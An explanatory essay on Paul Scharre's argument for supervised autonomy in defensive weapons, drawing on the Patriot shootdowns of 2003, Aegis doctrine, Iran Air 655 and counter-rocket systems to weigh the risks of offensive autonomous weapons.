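# Paul Scharre's case for supervised autonomy in defensive weapons

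## Who is Paul Scharre, and what does he mean by supervised autonomy?

Paul Scharre is an American defense analyst who writes about autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets without a person choosing each one. He led a reconnaissance team in the U.S. Army's 3rd Ranger Battalion, served several tours in Iraq and Afghanistan, and then became a civilian policy analyst in the Office of the Secretary of Defense. There he led the working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, according to his biography from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He left the Pentagon in 2013, according to a TIME profile, and has worked at CNAS since. He is now its executive vice president.

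Scharre states his views most fully in his book *Army of None* (2018). Much of its vocabulary comes from earlier CNAS papers, several of which he wrote with Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania. Scharre and Horowitz (2015) define the terms in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. A month later, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) published a primer on "meaningful human control", a phrase that had become a theme of United Nations talks on these weapons. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Scharre writes about accidents, leaving law and morality aside to consider only what makes human control effective. He addressed a UN expert group in Geneva in November 2017 (*Remarks by Paul Scharre to the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts*).

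Scharre defines a weapon system as a sensor that searches for targets, a decision-making element (a person or a computer) that decides whether to attack, and a munition that carries out the attack. When a fighter pilot fires an air-to-air missile, the weapon system is the aircraft, its radar, the pilot and the missile. The parts can also be far apart, as when a patrol plane spots an enemy ship and passes the position to a friendly vessel, which fires. An engagement is one use of such a system against one target, from detection to firing. Fratricide is an engagement that mistakenly targets one's own or an allied force.

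These definitions matter because nearly every modern weapon automates some task, such as tracking targets, ranking them or steering missiles toward them. Scharre is concerned with the whole engagement, and in particular with who picks the target.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Scharre sorts weapons by what the machine does when no person acts. A semi-autonomous weapon may find a target and recommend an attack, but it does not fire until someone approves, so the human is "in the loop". A supervised autonomous weapon carries out the entire engagement by itself and continues to the next one unless a person watching stops it, so the human is "on the loop". A fully autonomous weapon also fires by itself, but nobody can intervene while it operates, so the human is "out of the loop".

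A semi-autonomous weapon does nothing if its operator falls asleep, but a supervised weapon keeps firing at whatever meets its criteria.

The labels describe a relation between a person and a machine, and the same machine can move from one to another. Scharre's homely example is his robot vacuum cleaner. While he is in the house he can free it when it gets stuck, so it runs under supervision. Once he goes out it is fully autonomous, although nothing inside it has changed. (He reports coming home more than once to a dirty house and a spotless bathroom, the machine having shut itself in.)

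A South Korean gun turret, the Super aEgis II, is a more serious case. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describes its history in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017). The manufacturer, DODAAM, designed the turret to detect people, warn them and shoot them without an operator. Prospective buyers reportedly feared mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company gave it all three kinds of control. With a human in the loop, an operator must type a password to unlock the gun and then give the command to fire. With a human on the loop, the gun acts by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With humans out of the loop, nobody watches in real time. DODAAM said at the time that every customer had chosen to keep a human in the loop.

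According to Scharre and Horowitz, the person on the loop knows which targets the system is engaging and can halt it, but makes no positive decision to engage any of them. They concede that when an engagement takes only seconds, the supervisor may be unable to prevent the first wrong shot and can only shut the system down before it fires more of them.

Homing missiles are harder to place in this scheme because many are "fire and forget", meaning nobody can call them back after launch. Scharre and Horowitz class these missiles as semi-autonomous because a person chose the particular target, or group of targets, before launch, though they would look fully autonomous if the only test were whether a person could intervene afterwards. Scharre and Horowitz define an autonomous weapon as one that engages targets no human has specifically decided on. They use the word "decision" only for people,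 to avoid arguments about machine intelligence and free will.

Some critics answered that a missile with its own seeker already selects its target. Scharre and Horowitz replied that, on this reading, autonomous weapons have existed since the Second World War and the debate is unnecessary. This reply shows only that the critics' definition would be inconvenient, and an inconvenient definition can still be correct. Scharre's better answer depends on how much searching the missile can do.

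### Freedom to search

His second measure is a weapon's freedom in time and space, meaning how long it can search for a target and over how large an area. He explains it by comparing two weapons that both attack enemy radars.

The High-speed Anti-Radiation Missile, or HARM, is an American homing missile with a range of 90-plus kilometers and a top speed of more than 1,200 kilometers per hour, so it stays in the air for about four and a half minutes. The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area, searches for a target and destroys itself in striking it. It can cover up to 500 kilometers at no more than 185 kilometers per hour, which gives it at least 2.7 hours in the air by the 2015 paper's calculation, or over two and a half hours according to Scharre's book. By this rough estimate, which divides range by top speed, the Harpy has more than thirty times as long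 to search, and a more precise calculation is unlikely to close that gap.

The difference changes what the person who launches the weapon has to know. A HARM cannot wait for a radar to appear, so someone must aim it at a radar's known or likely position. Otherwise the missile runs out of fuel and is wasted. A Harpy's operator does not need to know where the radars are. The operator decides to destroy whatever enemy radars turn up in a certain area over the next few hours, without knowing which one the weapon will hit. Scharre therefore counts the HARM as semi-autonomous and the Harpy as fully autonomous.

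In the 2016 paper, he also imagines both weapons carrying the same faulty seeker, which mistakes friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. The HARM would attack such an object only if it lay within the seeker's narrow field of view during the short time the seeker was on. The Harpy would search a wide area for hours, so it would be more likely to find one. Each weapon can strike only once, so if the warheads are equal, the added danger comes entirely from the Harpy's freedom to search. After the first error, the operators can stop launching Harpies, but they may not be able to recall those already in the air.

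Scharre also thinks that the person firing a HARM can weigh the circumstances of the particular target, such as whether the radar is in a city. That is true to a point, but a pilot who has chosen a specific radar may still know little about what is next to it. Horowitz described this problem in a 2026 interview with Jordan Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. He pointed out that the radar might be on top of a school or a hospital, and that no one supervises the missile after launch.

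In *Army of None*, Scharre writes, "It is freedom, not intelligence, that defines an autonomous weapon." The Harpy can therefore be more autonomous than the HARM without having a better seeker. As early as 1982, the U.S. Navy had a missile with early-1980s electronics, the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, that could fly a search pattern over the ocean and attack a Soviet ship if it found one. Scharre regards it as the first operational fully autonomous weapon, though the Navy never fired it in combat and retired it in 1994. Conversely, a homing missile with far better target recognition would still be semi-autonomous as long as a person picked the target.

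A weapon's intelligence indirectly affects how much freedom militaries give it. They are reluctant to give much freedom to a weapon that recognizes targets poorly, and Scharre expects autonomous targeting to become feasible in more situations as recognition improves.

Some weapons are borderline cases. A land mine can stay armed for decades, but it cannot move. The American Sensor Fuzed Weapon scatters forty small devices over several acres, and each looks for a vehicle beneath it and fires a metal slug into the roof. Each device can search for only a few seconds, and whoever drops the weapon must already know that there are tanks below, so it is less autonomous than it sounds. Scharre likens it to a salvo of forty homing missiles. He gives no number of minutes or kilometers at which a weapon becomes autonomous. The working test seems to be whether a weapon would be useful to someone with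 no particular target in mind.

### Saturation attacks and the spread of automatic defenses

Supervised weapons are autonomous by Scharre's definition, because no person chooses each target. To explain why a military would want them, Scharre starts with the accuracy of guided weapons.

Before the Second World War, shells and bombs could not be steered after they were fired or dropped, and most of them missed, so a ship or base could often survive a bombardment. In 1943 Germany introduced torpedoes that steered toward the noise of a ship, and in the following decades homing weapons spread to air and ground combat. A defender who expects most incoming missiles to hit has to shoot them down. The attacker can respond with a saturation attack, launching so many missiles at once that the operators cannot deal with each one in time. Militaries use automatic defenses to counter these attacks.

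The time available can be very short. SIPRI gives six seconds from detection to launch for the Rapier, a British air defense missile. That would be far too slow for the systems that protect tanks, which may have to react before a person could approve anything. According to figures that SIPRI cites, a system that reacts in 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy fired it from at least 400 meters away, while a reaction time of half a millisecond would be enough at 10 meters.

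People still set the criteria beforehand for what the system should attack or ignore, sometimes with different rules for different directions, angles and speeds, and they decide when to switch it to automatic. Some systems let operators approve each engagement while threats are few and switch to automatic fire when there are too many.

*Army of None* names several kinds of defense that work in this way:

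- on ships, the American Aegis combat system and the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun for missiles that have come close;
- on land, air and missile defenses such as the American Patriot;
- around bases, systems that shoot down rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, such as the German MANTIS;
- on armored vehicles, "active protection" systems such as the Israeli Trophy and the Russian Arena, which destroy incoming rockets and missiles just before they hit.

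Scharre calls all of these supervised, which is generous for the vehicle systems. SIPRI judged that they act too fast for a person to supervise the engagement, let alone authorize it, although the crew can override the system or shut it down. A tank crew on the loop therefore has no real chance of vetoing a particular shot.

In 2018 Scharre wrote that at least thirty nations employed supervised autonomous weapons. The number comes from his 2015 paper with Horowitz, which listed thirty countries that "employ or have in development" at least one such system, a slightly looser claim. In the 2026 interview, Horowitz said "basically 40 militaries" had deployed them since the early 1980s, but he was speaking without a published list. SIPRI counted at least 89 countries with automatic air defense systems in 2017, 63 of which had deployed more than one type. It used a wider category that includes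 Soviet missiles dating from 1957, so the difference between its count and Scharre's does not measure growth. SIPRI found vehicle protection systems in only ten countries.

Scharre stresses that militaries have used these weapons narrowly, no matter how many countries own them. The weapons defend ships, vehicles and bases with people in them, and they generally shoot at objects such as missiles, rockets and aircraft, not at people. Their supervisors watch in real time from the same place as the weapon, so they could in principle disable it by hand if it stopped responding to commands. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in late 2025, he still described such defenses as a "very narrow domain" of machine control over warfare.

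Scharre argues that a military may let some defensive weapons fire without approval for each shot when attacks come too fast for approval, provided that a person watches the weapon and can stop it. He does not extend this argument to offensive weapons that hunt for targets on their own.

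## What did Patriot, Aegis and counter-rocket guns show him?

Scharre takes most of his evidence about supervision from the American military. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the Army's Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The Navy's Aegis ships also rely on elaborate automation, but when his book came out in 2018 they had gone almost thirty years without a comparable mistake. (An Aegis cruiser ended that run in December 2024 by shooting down a U.S. Navy F/A-18.)

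### Two Patriot shootdowns

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control trailer. It can run in manual mode, with a person in the loop, or in auto-fire mode, with the person on the loop. Crews can choose different modes for different threats. In 2003 their job was to stop ballistic missiles. They had no general role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles such as the HARM, which home in on radars.

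One battery in Kuwait had older equipment than its crew had trained on. The equipment could not exchange data with the rest of the battalion, so the crew could communicate with it only by radio. On the night of March 23 (March 24 in Scharre's 2016 paper), a British Tornado was descending toward its base nearby, and the battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile. A friend-or-foe signal, a coded reply that identifies an aircraft to friendly radars, should have exposed the mistake. The Tornado was not sending one, for reasons that remain unclear, and nobody had loaded the codes into the battery's computer anyway.

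The officer in charge was a 22-year-old second lieutenant just out of training. She radioed other units to ask whether they saw the missile. None did, but their radars might have been in the wrong place. She had about a minute to decide, according to a British inquiry quoted by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding in *Machine Failing* (2024). She approved the shot, which killed both men in the aircraft. The Army later cleared her of wrongdoing.

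Scharre says three safeguards failed together: the computer's identification of the target, the friend-or-foe system and the person. He attributes the last failure to automation bias, meaning uncritical trust in what an automated system reports. Army investigators had criticized a Patriot culture of "trusting the system without question." That criticism may describe the Patriot force well, but it fits this lieutenant less well, because she did question the system and had almost no independent information to contradict it with.

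After the Tornado shootdown, the Army ordered crews to use manual mode against anti-radiation missiles. It also had them keep their launchers on standby, so a battery could track targets but not fire until someone brought the launchers to "ready". Auto-fire stayed on for ballistic missiles.

On April 2, a Patriot unit on the road to Baghdad falsely detected a ballistic missile, probably because of interference between Patriot radars, which the Army had strung out along the highway instead of spreading over an area. The battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), the director only wanted to prepare for an engagement, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. Two missiles launched at once. Each missile's seeker searched for the ballistic missile but apparently found a U.S.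 Navy F/A-18 instead, and the missiles killed its pilot.

Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, led the Army's research on operator vigilance after the shootdowns. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the missiles in flight. Hawley considered this hindsight because he doubted the crew knew what the missiles were heading for.

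In his 2016 paper, Scharre writes that humans were "in the loop for both engagements". Yet the same paper says the second battery was in auto-fire, "not a semi-autonomous, mode", so by his own definitions the person was on the loop. Someone had to bring the launchers to ready, as his later book says more carefully, but that person did not mean to approve a shot. The classification matters because the F/A-18 shootdown would otherwise not count as a case of supervised autonomy, the kind of control Scharre defends.

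### How often did Patriot make mistakes?

Patriot batteries carried out eleven engagements in the war, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two that hit friendly aircraft. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called this 18 percent fratricide rate unacceptable. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged eight of the nine missile interceptions successful and the ninth probably so. Scharre's book gives a fratricide rate of 25 percent, or three in twelve, because it adds an incident in which an American F-16 destroyed a Patriot radar. The Patriot did not fire in that case, so two in eleven is the better figure for how often Patriot engagements hit friendly aircraft.

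The rate is much lower when measured against the number of times Patriot could have shot down a friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights, and there were about 60 Patriot batteries, so the Defense Science Board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft "in the millions". The Board did not show its calculation, but if every battery observed every flight once, there would have been about 2.5 million observations (41,000 times 60). Two shootdowns in 2.5 million observations is a rate of less than one in a million.

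Scharre uses these numbers to show how a good test result can mislead. Suppose that testers find a weapon to be 99.99 percent safe, so that it wrongly attacks a friendly force in one encounter out of 10,000. Officials might reasonably approve it. Over a million encounters, however, the expected number of mistakes is

1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100.

He says "hundreds" because there may have been several million encounters in Iraq. Even an error rate of one in a million would give about a 63 percent chance of at least one shootdown over a million independent encounters.

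Real encounters are not independent, though. A battery without the right friend-or-foe codes endangers every friendly aircraft that passes, while most aircraft on most days look nothing like a missile. Two shootdowns are also too few to establish a rate. Under the usual statistical model for rare events, they are compatible with an expected number from about 0.2 to 7 for a campaign of this kind. The arithmetic supports Scharre's warning about scale, but a commander cannot use it to predict how many shootdowns will happen next time.

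The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot's operators more control. The system's operating procedures were "largely automatic", which would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The board also cautioned that there was often too little data to determine exactly what had gone wrong.

### Where the trust came from

Hawley traces the problem to the decision to base the logic of Patriot's automatic mode on Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A commander in a nuclear war would accept a high risk of mistakes, and there would be little else at that altitude to hit. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where aircraft fly. When the Army first fielded it in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

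That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot needed the automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley says the Army came home too pleased with the system, then cut its crews' training and experience. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) quotes an Army briefing that acknowledged part of this. Officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air had "atrophied".

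Hawley had warned about these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper. He later concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system." He also doubts that training can fully solve the problem, because people are bad at watching a machine for hours and then taking over within seconds. He still supports automatic fire against saturation attacks, where a crew could also fail by interfering too much.

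### How Aegis crews use automatic fire

Aegis links a warship's radar to its weapons. Scharre went to the Navy's training center in Dahlgren, Virginia, where its commander, Captain Pete Galluch, showed him the system's four settings for engaging targets.

| Setting | What the computer does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks objects on radar | Directs each engagement |
| Semi-Auto | Works out part of how to hit the target | Decides whether to fire |
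| Auto SM | Automates more of the engagement | Must still act before the ship fires |
| Auto-Special | Fires at whatever meets its criteria | Watches, and can stop it |

Only Auto-Special puts the person on the loop. A ship can use several settings at once, such as Auto SM against aircraft and Auto-Special against cruise missiles, which give less warning.

The crew writes rules, which the Navy calls doctrine statements, for how the computer should treat each kind of threat. Officers and senior sailors begin this work months before a deployment, using intelligence about the region, and the captain approves the result. Some statements are for ordinary conditions, when there is time to evaluate each threat. Others are for saturation attacks, and the captain can activate a package of those with one button. When the ship arrives in a new area, the crew runs its doctrine with the weapons disabled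 to see whether anything there would cause the system to fire.

The fire inhibit switch disables the weapons. A key must be inserted and turned to green before any weapon can fire. While the switch is at red, no voltage reaches the weapons, whatever the computer calculates. Only the captain can activate weapons doctrine, or delegate that power in writing to the officer on watch. Galluch had eighteen years of experience when he took command of his own ship, and he told Scharre he was comfortable sailing for months with no doctrine active.

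Galluch's sailors then engaged simulated targets. In manual mode they identified a target and launched a missile in under a minute. In Semi-Auto they took less than half as long. For Auto-Special, they activated the doctrine but left the key at red, so nothing happened until Galluch ordered it turned to green. The computer fired within a few seconds, and the officer immediately turned the key back to red. In the last run, the crew let the computer fire and then destroyed the missile it had launched while it was in flight.

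Scharre had expected the sailors to sit back, and he was struck by how little they trusted the automation. But this was a demonstration for a visitor, with one target at a time. In a saturation attack, the crew could hardly turn the key back after each shot without losing the speed that Auto-Special is meant to provide.

The drill also resembles the F/A-18 shootdown more than Scharre acknowledges. In both, an automatic mode was already on, and releasing a separate control that held back the weapons caused a launch. Galluch's crew knew what turning the key would do, but the Patriot director did not know, or had forgotten, what "ready" would do. A second switch is therefore a weak safeguard unless the person using it knows which mode is active.

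Scharre also sees a difference in who writes each system's rules. Aegis doctrine reflects what a captain wants the ship to do on a particular deployment. Patriot crews in 2003 had a handful of modes, and designers had written the rules for those modes years earlier.

### Iran Air 655

The Navy's caution follows a disaster on July 3, 1988, when the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter and radioed warnings, but got no answer. The captain ordered two missiles fired, and they killed all 290 people on board.

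A person made this decision, and Scharre thinks more automation might have helped. The airliner was on a commercial route and sending an identification signal, so Aegis should not have fired on it if it were following well-written doctrine. The amount of information that overwhelmed the crew would not have overloaded a computer. Ding reports that the official inquiry found that Aegis correctly showed the aircraft climbing while the crew reported that it was descending.

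Automation may have contributed to the Vincennes crew's mistake. Ding cites evidence that Aegis may have automatically changed the airliner's track number, the label that sailors use to ask the system about an object. The old number then went to a U.S. Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. When the crew asked about the old number, they may have received data on that aircraft, which really was descending. If this reconstruction is right, one automatic function helped cause the mistake that Scharre hopes another would have prevented. Doctrine that withheld fire could still have protected the airliner if the captain had not overridden it.

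### Counter-rocket guns

Scharre prefers the arrangement used in the American counter-rocket, artillery and mortar system (C-RAM), which protects bases from incoming rounds. Its radars automatically detect and track each round. Friendly aircraft often fly nearby, so the system also marks a "Do Not Engage Sector" around each of them. A person then checks that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that the area is clear before pressing a button to authorize the engagement.

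As Scharre describes it, C-RAM has a human in the loop, though he groups similar base defenses in other countries with supervised weapons. He thinks it could in theory work safely alone. The machine keeps track of friendly aircraft more reliably than people can, while the person is there for situations the designers did not foresee. Having a person approve each engagement also makes a fault less likely to cause a series of wrong shots.

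Scharre relies on a program briefing and one operator's description, and gives no accident record to compare with Patriot's. An operator who only confirms what the screen shows could develop the same automation bias. He accepts this, and says that without suitable training the operator would be in the loop in name only.

The example also somewhat weakens his case for supervised fire. If a person can approve shots at mortar rounds, other defenses may need their automatic modes less often than their owners think. Scharre himself believes that in many future uses a person could approve targets without much delay.

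### Are such accidents inevitable?

To explain the Patriot shootdowns, Scharre turns to the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some technologies will have accidents however hard people try to prevent them. Perrow's theory applies to systems that are both complex, so that their parts can interact in ways nobody foresaw, and "tightly coupled", so that a failure in one part quickly affects others. He called the results normal accidents, which are rare but will happen given enough time. His standard example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where several small faults combined within thirteen seconds and the operators could not tell what was wrong.

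The false missile track fits this theory well. The Tornado shootdown fits it less well, because testers already knew that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, and exercises had repeatedly shown that the friend-or-foe system worked poorly. Scharre calls the shootdowns inevitable in his book but later says that better practices might have prevented them. He can hold both views only if he means that some accident was bound to happen, but not these two in particular.

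The better practices come from what researchers call high-reliability organizations. These run hazardous systems with very few accidents, through thorough training, constant attention to what might go wrong and learning from near misses. U.S. Navy submarines are Scharre's best example. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost sixteen to causes other than combat, about one every three years. It then began a strict program of inspection and certification called SUBSAFE, and as of his 2016 paper it had never lost a certified submarine. (The USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968, was not certified.)

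Scharre puts the Aegis crews in the same class. Hawley wrote in 2017 that Army Patriot units still did not belong in it, and in an interview for Scharre's book he called the Army "too sloppy an organization" for the rigor such systems require. The Army judges Patriot commanders by how many trained crews they have ready, so demanding exercises can count against them. Aegis crews use their equipment every day at sea and find out how well they are doing. The Army improved its training after 2003 and now teaches crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley says similar mistakes still occur when operational tests depart from the script.

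The comparison between Patriot and Aegis suggests that good organization helps, but it does not isolate the effect. The Patriot shootdowns happened within weeks of each other in a crowded wartime sky, while most of the Aegis record up to 2018 came from peacetime. Scharre concedes that peacetime practice may not carry over to war, where conditions are unfamiliar and an enemy is trying to make the system fail. He also cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who studied the safety of American nuclear weapons expecting to side with the high-reliability school but was persuaded by Perrow.

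These accidents also don't show which kind of human control is safest. A person approved the shot at the Tornado, an automatic mode fired on the false track that led to the F/A-18, and a captain decided to attack the airliner. The accidents do show that human approval doesn't always prevent a wrong shot.

### Did the software set the crews up to fail?

Ding thinks both schools start too late, because they concentrate on what happens after a military has a system in service. He looks at how contractors develop the software. The Pentagon has usually followed a "waterfall" model, in which officials fix the requirements first, and design, testing and delivery follow in order. Users get a serious look at the system only near the end, when major changes are slow and expensive. According to Ding, this leads to accidents in three ways: displays are confusing, developers miss problems that users would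 have noticed, and known faults remain because it is too late to fix them.

Scharre's main source on Aegis is Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built the system. Jaffe had served on ships with earlier versions of such equipment, and he argued unsuccessfully for a display showing how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. Without it, sailors had to compare altitudes taken at different times and work out the change themselves, even in combat. Jaffe recalled that the Navy's review of the software requirements consisted of one meeting of a few hours.

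Ding points to faults in Patriot that testing and exercises had exposed before the war. He argues that more experienced operators would have helped only a little, since they would still have had poor information and hardly any time. This account explains the Tornado shootdown better than Perrow's theory does, although Ding agrees that the false missile track was the kind of surprise Perrow had in mind. He also admits that all three explanations apply in many of his cases, which makes it hard to say how much each contributes. Hawley, the source of much of his Patriot evidence, blames both the waterfall model and the Army's training.

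The development process cannot be the whole explanation, because the waterfall model produced both Patriot and Aegis. It may account for the poor displays on the Vincennes, but not for how long Aegis crews then went without a similar accident. Ding's one success story is software that the Air Force developed with constant feedback from users and relied on to schedule flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, a task that did not require telling a friendly aircraft from an incoming missile.

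## Why does he accept supervised defense but doubt offensive autonomous weapons?

Scharre assumes that any complex weapon will eventually fail. In his 2016 paper, he compares weapons by their "damage potential", the harm a failing weapon can do before someone stops it, and weighs that danger against how much a military needs the weapon. He accepts supervised defenses because militaries clearly need them against saturation attacks and have used them narrowly. He thinks offensive weapons that choose their own targets could do more harm, and he is not convinced that anyone needs them.

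### How much harm can a failing weapon do?

Scharre uses "failure" to mean that a weapon does something its operator did not intend, even if no part has broken. Operators can keep control either by predicting how the weapon will behave and using it only where it will behave well, or by stepping in when it doesn't. Damage potential concerns the harm that could follow when the prediction is wrong.

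The damage an autonomous weapon could do if it fails depends first on its inherent hazard, meaning what it carries, what it shoots at and where. A weapon with 2,000-pound bombs is more hazardous than one with a taser, and a weapon that targets people endangers civilians more than one that targets only tanks or radars. The potential damage also grows with the time a person needs to correct the failure, the rate of fire, the amount of ammunition and the area the weapon can reach. An intercontinental bomber carrying 40,000 pounds of bombs has a far higher damage potential than a small drone with a pistol, even if both are fully autonomous.

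Scharre gives no formula for combining these factors, but an example with invented numbers shows how they interact. Suppose a faulty gun holds 20 rounds and fires at a wrong target every 5 seconds, and a supervisor needs 30 seconds to notice the fault and stop it. The gun fires 30 ÷ 5 = 6 wrong shots before the supervisor stops it. With no supervisor, it fires all 20. If a person has to approve each shot and realizes something is wrong after the first, it fires 1.

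The totals grow if several guns have the same fault. Here are the results for ten of them failing at once, assuming that no crew warns the others in time:

| Type of control | Wrong shots, one gun | Wrong shots, ten guns |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each shot | 1 | 10 |
| A person supervises and can stop the gun | 6 | 60 |
| Nobody can step in | 20 | 200 |

Scharre worries more about the same failure repeating across many weapons than about any single malfunction. Identical weapons run identical software, so a bug or successful hack that affects one probably affects them all. Soldiers make mistakes too, but thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. Autonomous weapons could therefore make fewer mistakes than people and still be more dangerous, because many of them could fail at once.

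People vary less than this suggests when they have had the same training and see the same display, as Patriot crews did. The "1" is also the most optimistic number in the table, because an operator who believes the screen may approve all twenty shots.

Scharre claims only that a person can stop a weapon from repeating a wrong shot, and he thinks this happened with Patriot. The F/A-18 shootdown had such an unusual cause that it probably would not have happened again, but the conditions behind the Tornado shootdown could easily have recurred. If nobody had been able to halt the batteries, he writes, there could have been "far more fratricides".

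### Why supervised defense is worth the risk

Scharre acknowledges that supervised weapons do worse on this measure than weapons that wait for approval, and he prefers that a person approve each shot wherever there is time. But he also follows Perrow's rule of comparing the harm a dangerous system could do with the harm of going without it. A ship that waits for approval during a saturation attack may be sunk before its crew has dealt with half of the missiles. Scharre expects such attacks to become harder to stop as attackers learn to send larger numbers of weapons that maneuver faster and coordinate with one another.

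Militaries have also kept the risk down by using these defenses narrowly. The weapons protect only places and vehicles with people in them, and they target objects rather than people. A person supervises them in real time, and the operators are on site.

The last limit matters because operators on site control the weapon through wires, which an enemy cannot jam as easily as a radio link, and they can shut it down without its software. A remote supervisor needs the software to do so, which means a single hack could both make the weapon fire when it should not and prevent the supervisor from stopping it.

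Limiting these weapons to attacking objects protects people less than it appears to, because many objects have people inside. In 2003, Patriot killed three airmen after misclassifying their aircraft as missiles. The limit does rule out weapons that target people, which would be much harder to use near civilians.

Militaries have stayed within these limits so far, but the technology would also let them put the same automatic mode on an unoccupied vehicle and supervise it from another continent.

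### Why he doubts the offensive case

To show how offensive use differs, Scharre imagines a drone that hunts for enemy radars, carries several missiles and returns to base. One version sends a picture of each radar to a person and waits for approval, while the other attacks by itself. If the seeker mistakes friendly equipment for enemy radars, the supervised version might make one bad attack before its operator notices the error. The autonomous version, which might roam for 8 to 24 hours over thousands of miles, could keep attacking until it runs out of missiles, whereas a Harpy can hit only one wrong target.

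Launching a Harpy is already a decision to use force, but a drone that can return can also patrol before a war has started. Sending out an armed autonomous drone during a crisis might leave the decision to start shooting to the drone. It could correctly identify an enemy radar and attack it when no one on its own side wanted a fight.

Scharre compares this danger to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped drive the Dow Jones index down nearly 10 percent within minutes. Stock exchanges have since added automatic halts for sudden price drops, which stopped trading more than a thousand times on one day in August 2015. No comparable authority could halt fighting between two armies, so he fears a "flash war" in which autonomous weapons react to one another faster than anyone can intervene.

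The benefit of offensive autonomous weapons would have to be large to justify such risks, and Scharre finds it "less clear" than the benefit of supervised defense. A military would want full autonomy mainly if it expected to lose contact with its drones, but he argues that jamming seldom cuts off all communication. Capable militaries have links that resist jamming, although these have a short range and cannot carry much data. A person in a nearby aircraft could use such a link to view an image of the target and approve the attack. The drones would fly ahead into the most dangerous area while the people directing them stayed farther back.

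He also calls it "a strange choice" for a military to cut the link on purpose to keep hackers out. Malicious software can still get in during maintenance, and without a link nobody could take back control.

Scharre illustrates the human role he wants to keep with an incident from the 1999 air war over Kosovo. An American F-15E crew had launched a remotely guided weapon at a radar site in Serbia. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer guiding the weapon steered it into an empty field. The recording later showed the outline of an Orthodox church and nothing that was clearly a radar. In Scharre's account, the officer was doing three jobs at once: steering the weapon, judging whether the target was worth the harm, and acting as a safeguard when the plan turned out to be wrong. He expects machines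 to take over the steering but thinks the other two jobs may be far harder to automate.

Scharre's argument about need depends on a military having jam-resistant radios and crewed aircraft that can survive close to the front. He notes that communication is difficult underwater, and that a country fighting for its existence may reasonably accept bigger risks. A weaker army that could not keep an aircraft near its drones would have a stronger reason to let the drones choose targets. Scharre has shown only that a well-equipped military can often do without offensive autonomy.

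He doesn't expect careful management to make up for the risk either. The U.S. Navy's strict safety program for submarines works in one small and unusual community, and he thinks it would be "effectively impossible" to hold every user of autonomous weapons in many countries to that standard. Militaries have not always taken such care even with nuclear weapons. In 2007 an American B-52 carried six of them between two air bases without the crew knowing. Autonomous weapons would be less destructive and have a reputation for precision, so militaries might handle them less carefully.

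### Weapons that target people

Scharre considers the military value of fully autonomous anti-personnel weapons "questionable, at best". Soldiers on foot don't arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot, as missiles may. Waves of infantry have not worked well against defended positions since the invention of the machine gun, so a defender hardly needs an autonomous weapon to stop them. On offense, he expects jamming mostly around radars, missile launchers and airfields, where the useful targets are equipment rather than people.

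The point about speed is convincing. The point about jamming would fail if ordinary infantry units had jammers, because an attacker would then have the same reason to want autonomy against soldiers as against radars. Scharre could still object that such weapons pose a greater danger to civilians, but he could no longer say that they would bring little advantage.

He allows that an unattended vehicle might need some way to keep people from tampering with it. For that he prefers non-lethal measures.

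### What should a weapon do when it loses contact?

Even a good link can fail, so somebody has to decide in advance what an uncrewed vehicle will do without one. Scharre describes three options:

- **Fail-safe:** the vehicle attacks only targets that a person has already approved. It may defend itself by jamming or by other non-lethal means.
- **Fail-dangerous:** it attacks only approved targets, but may also use limited, proportional lethal force to defend itself.
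- **Fail-deadly:** it may attack new targets that nobody has approved, and may use lethal force to defend itself.

A fail-safe vehicle remains semi-autonomous when it loses its communications link, but a fail-deadly one becomes a fully autonomous weapon, so an enemy could trigger this change by jamming the link. Scharre thinks the fail-dangerous option, which lets the vehicle fire in self-defense, "might be warranted" even for a military that has given up offensive autonomous weapons. He acknowledges that any such shot would be fully autonomous.

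### Is offense versus defense the right line?

That concession makes the distinction between offense and defense harder to maintain. A vehicle that fires in self-defense while out of contact has no crew to protect, no live supervisor and no operator close enough to switch it off. It lacks three of the four limits that made supervised defense acceptable, so the case for accepting it rests mostly on calling it "defense".

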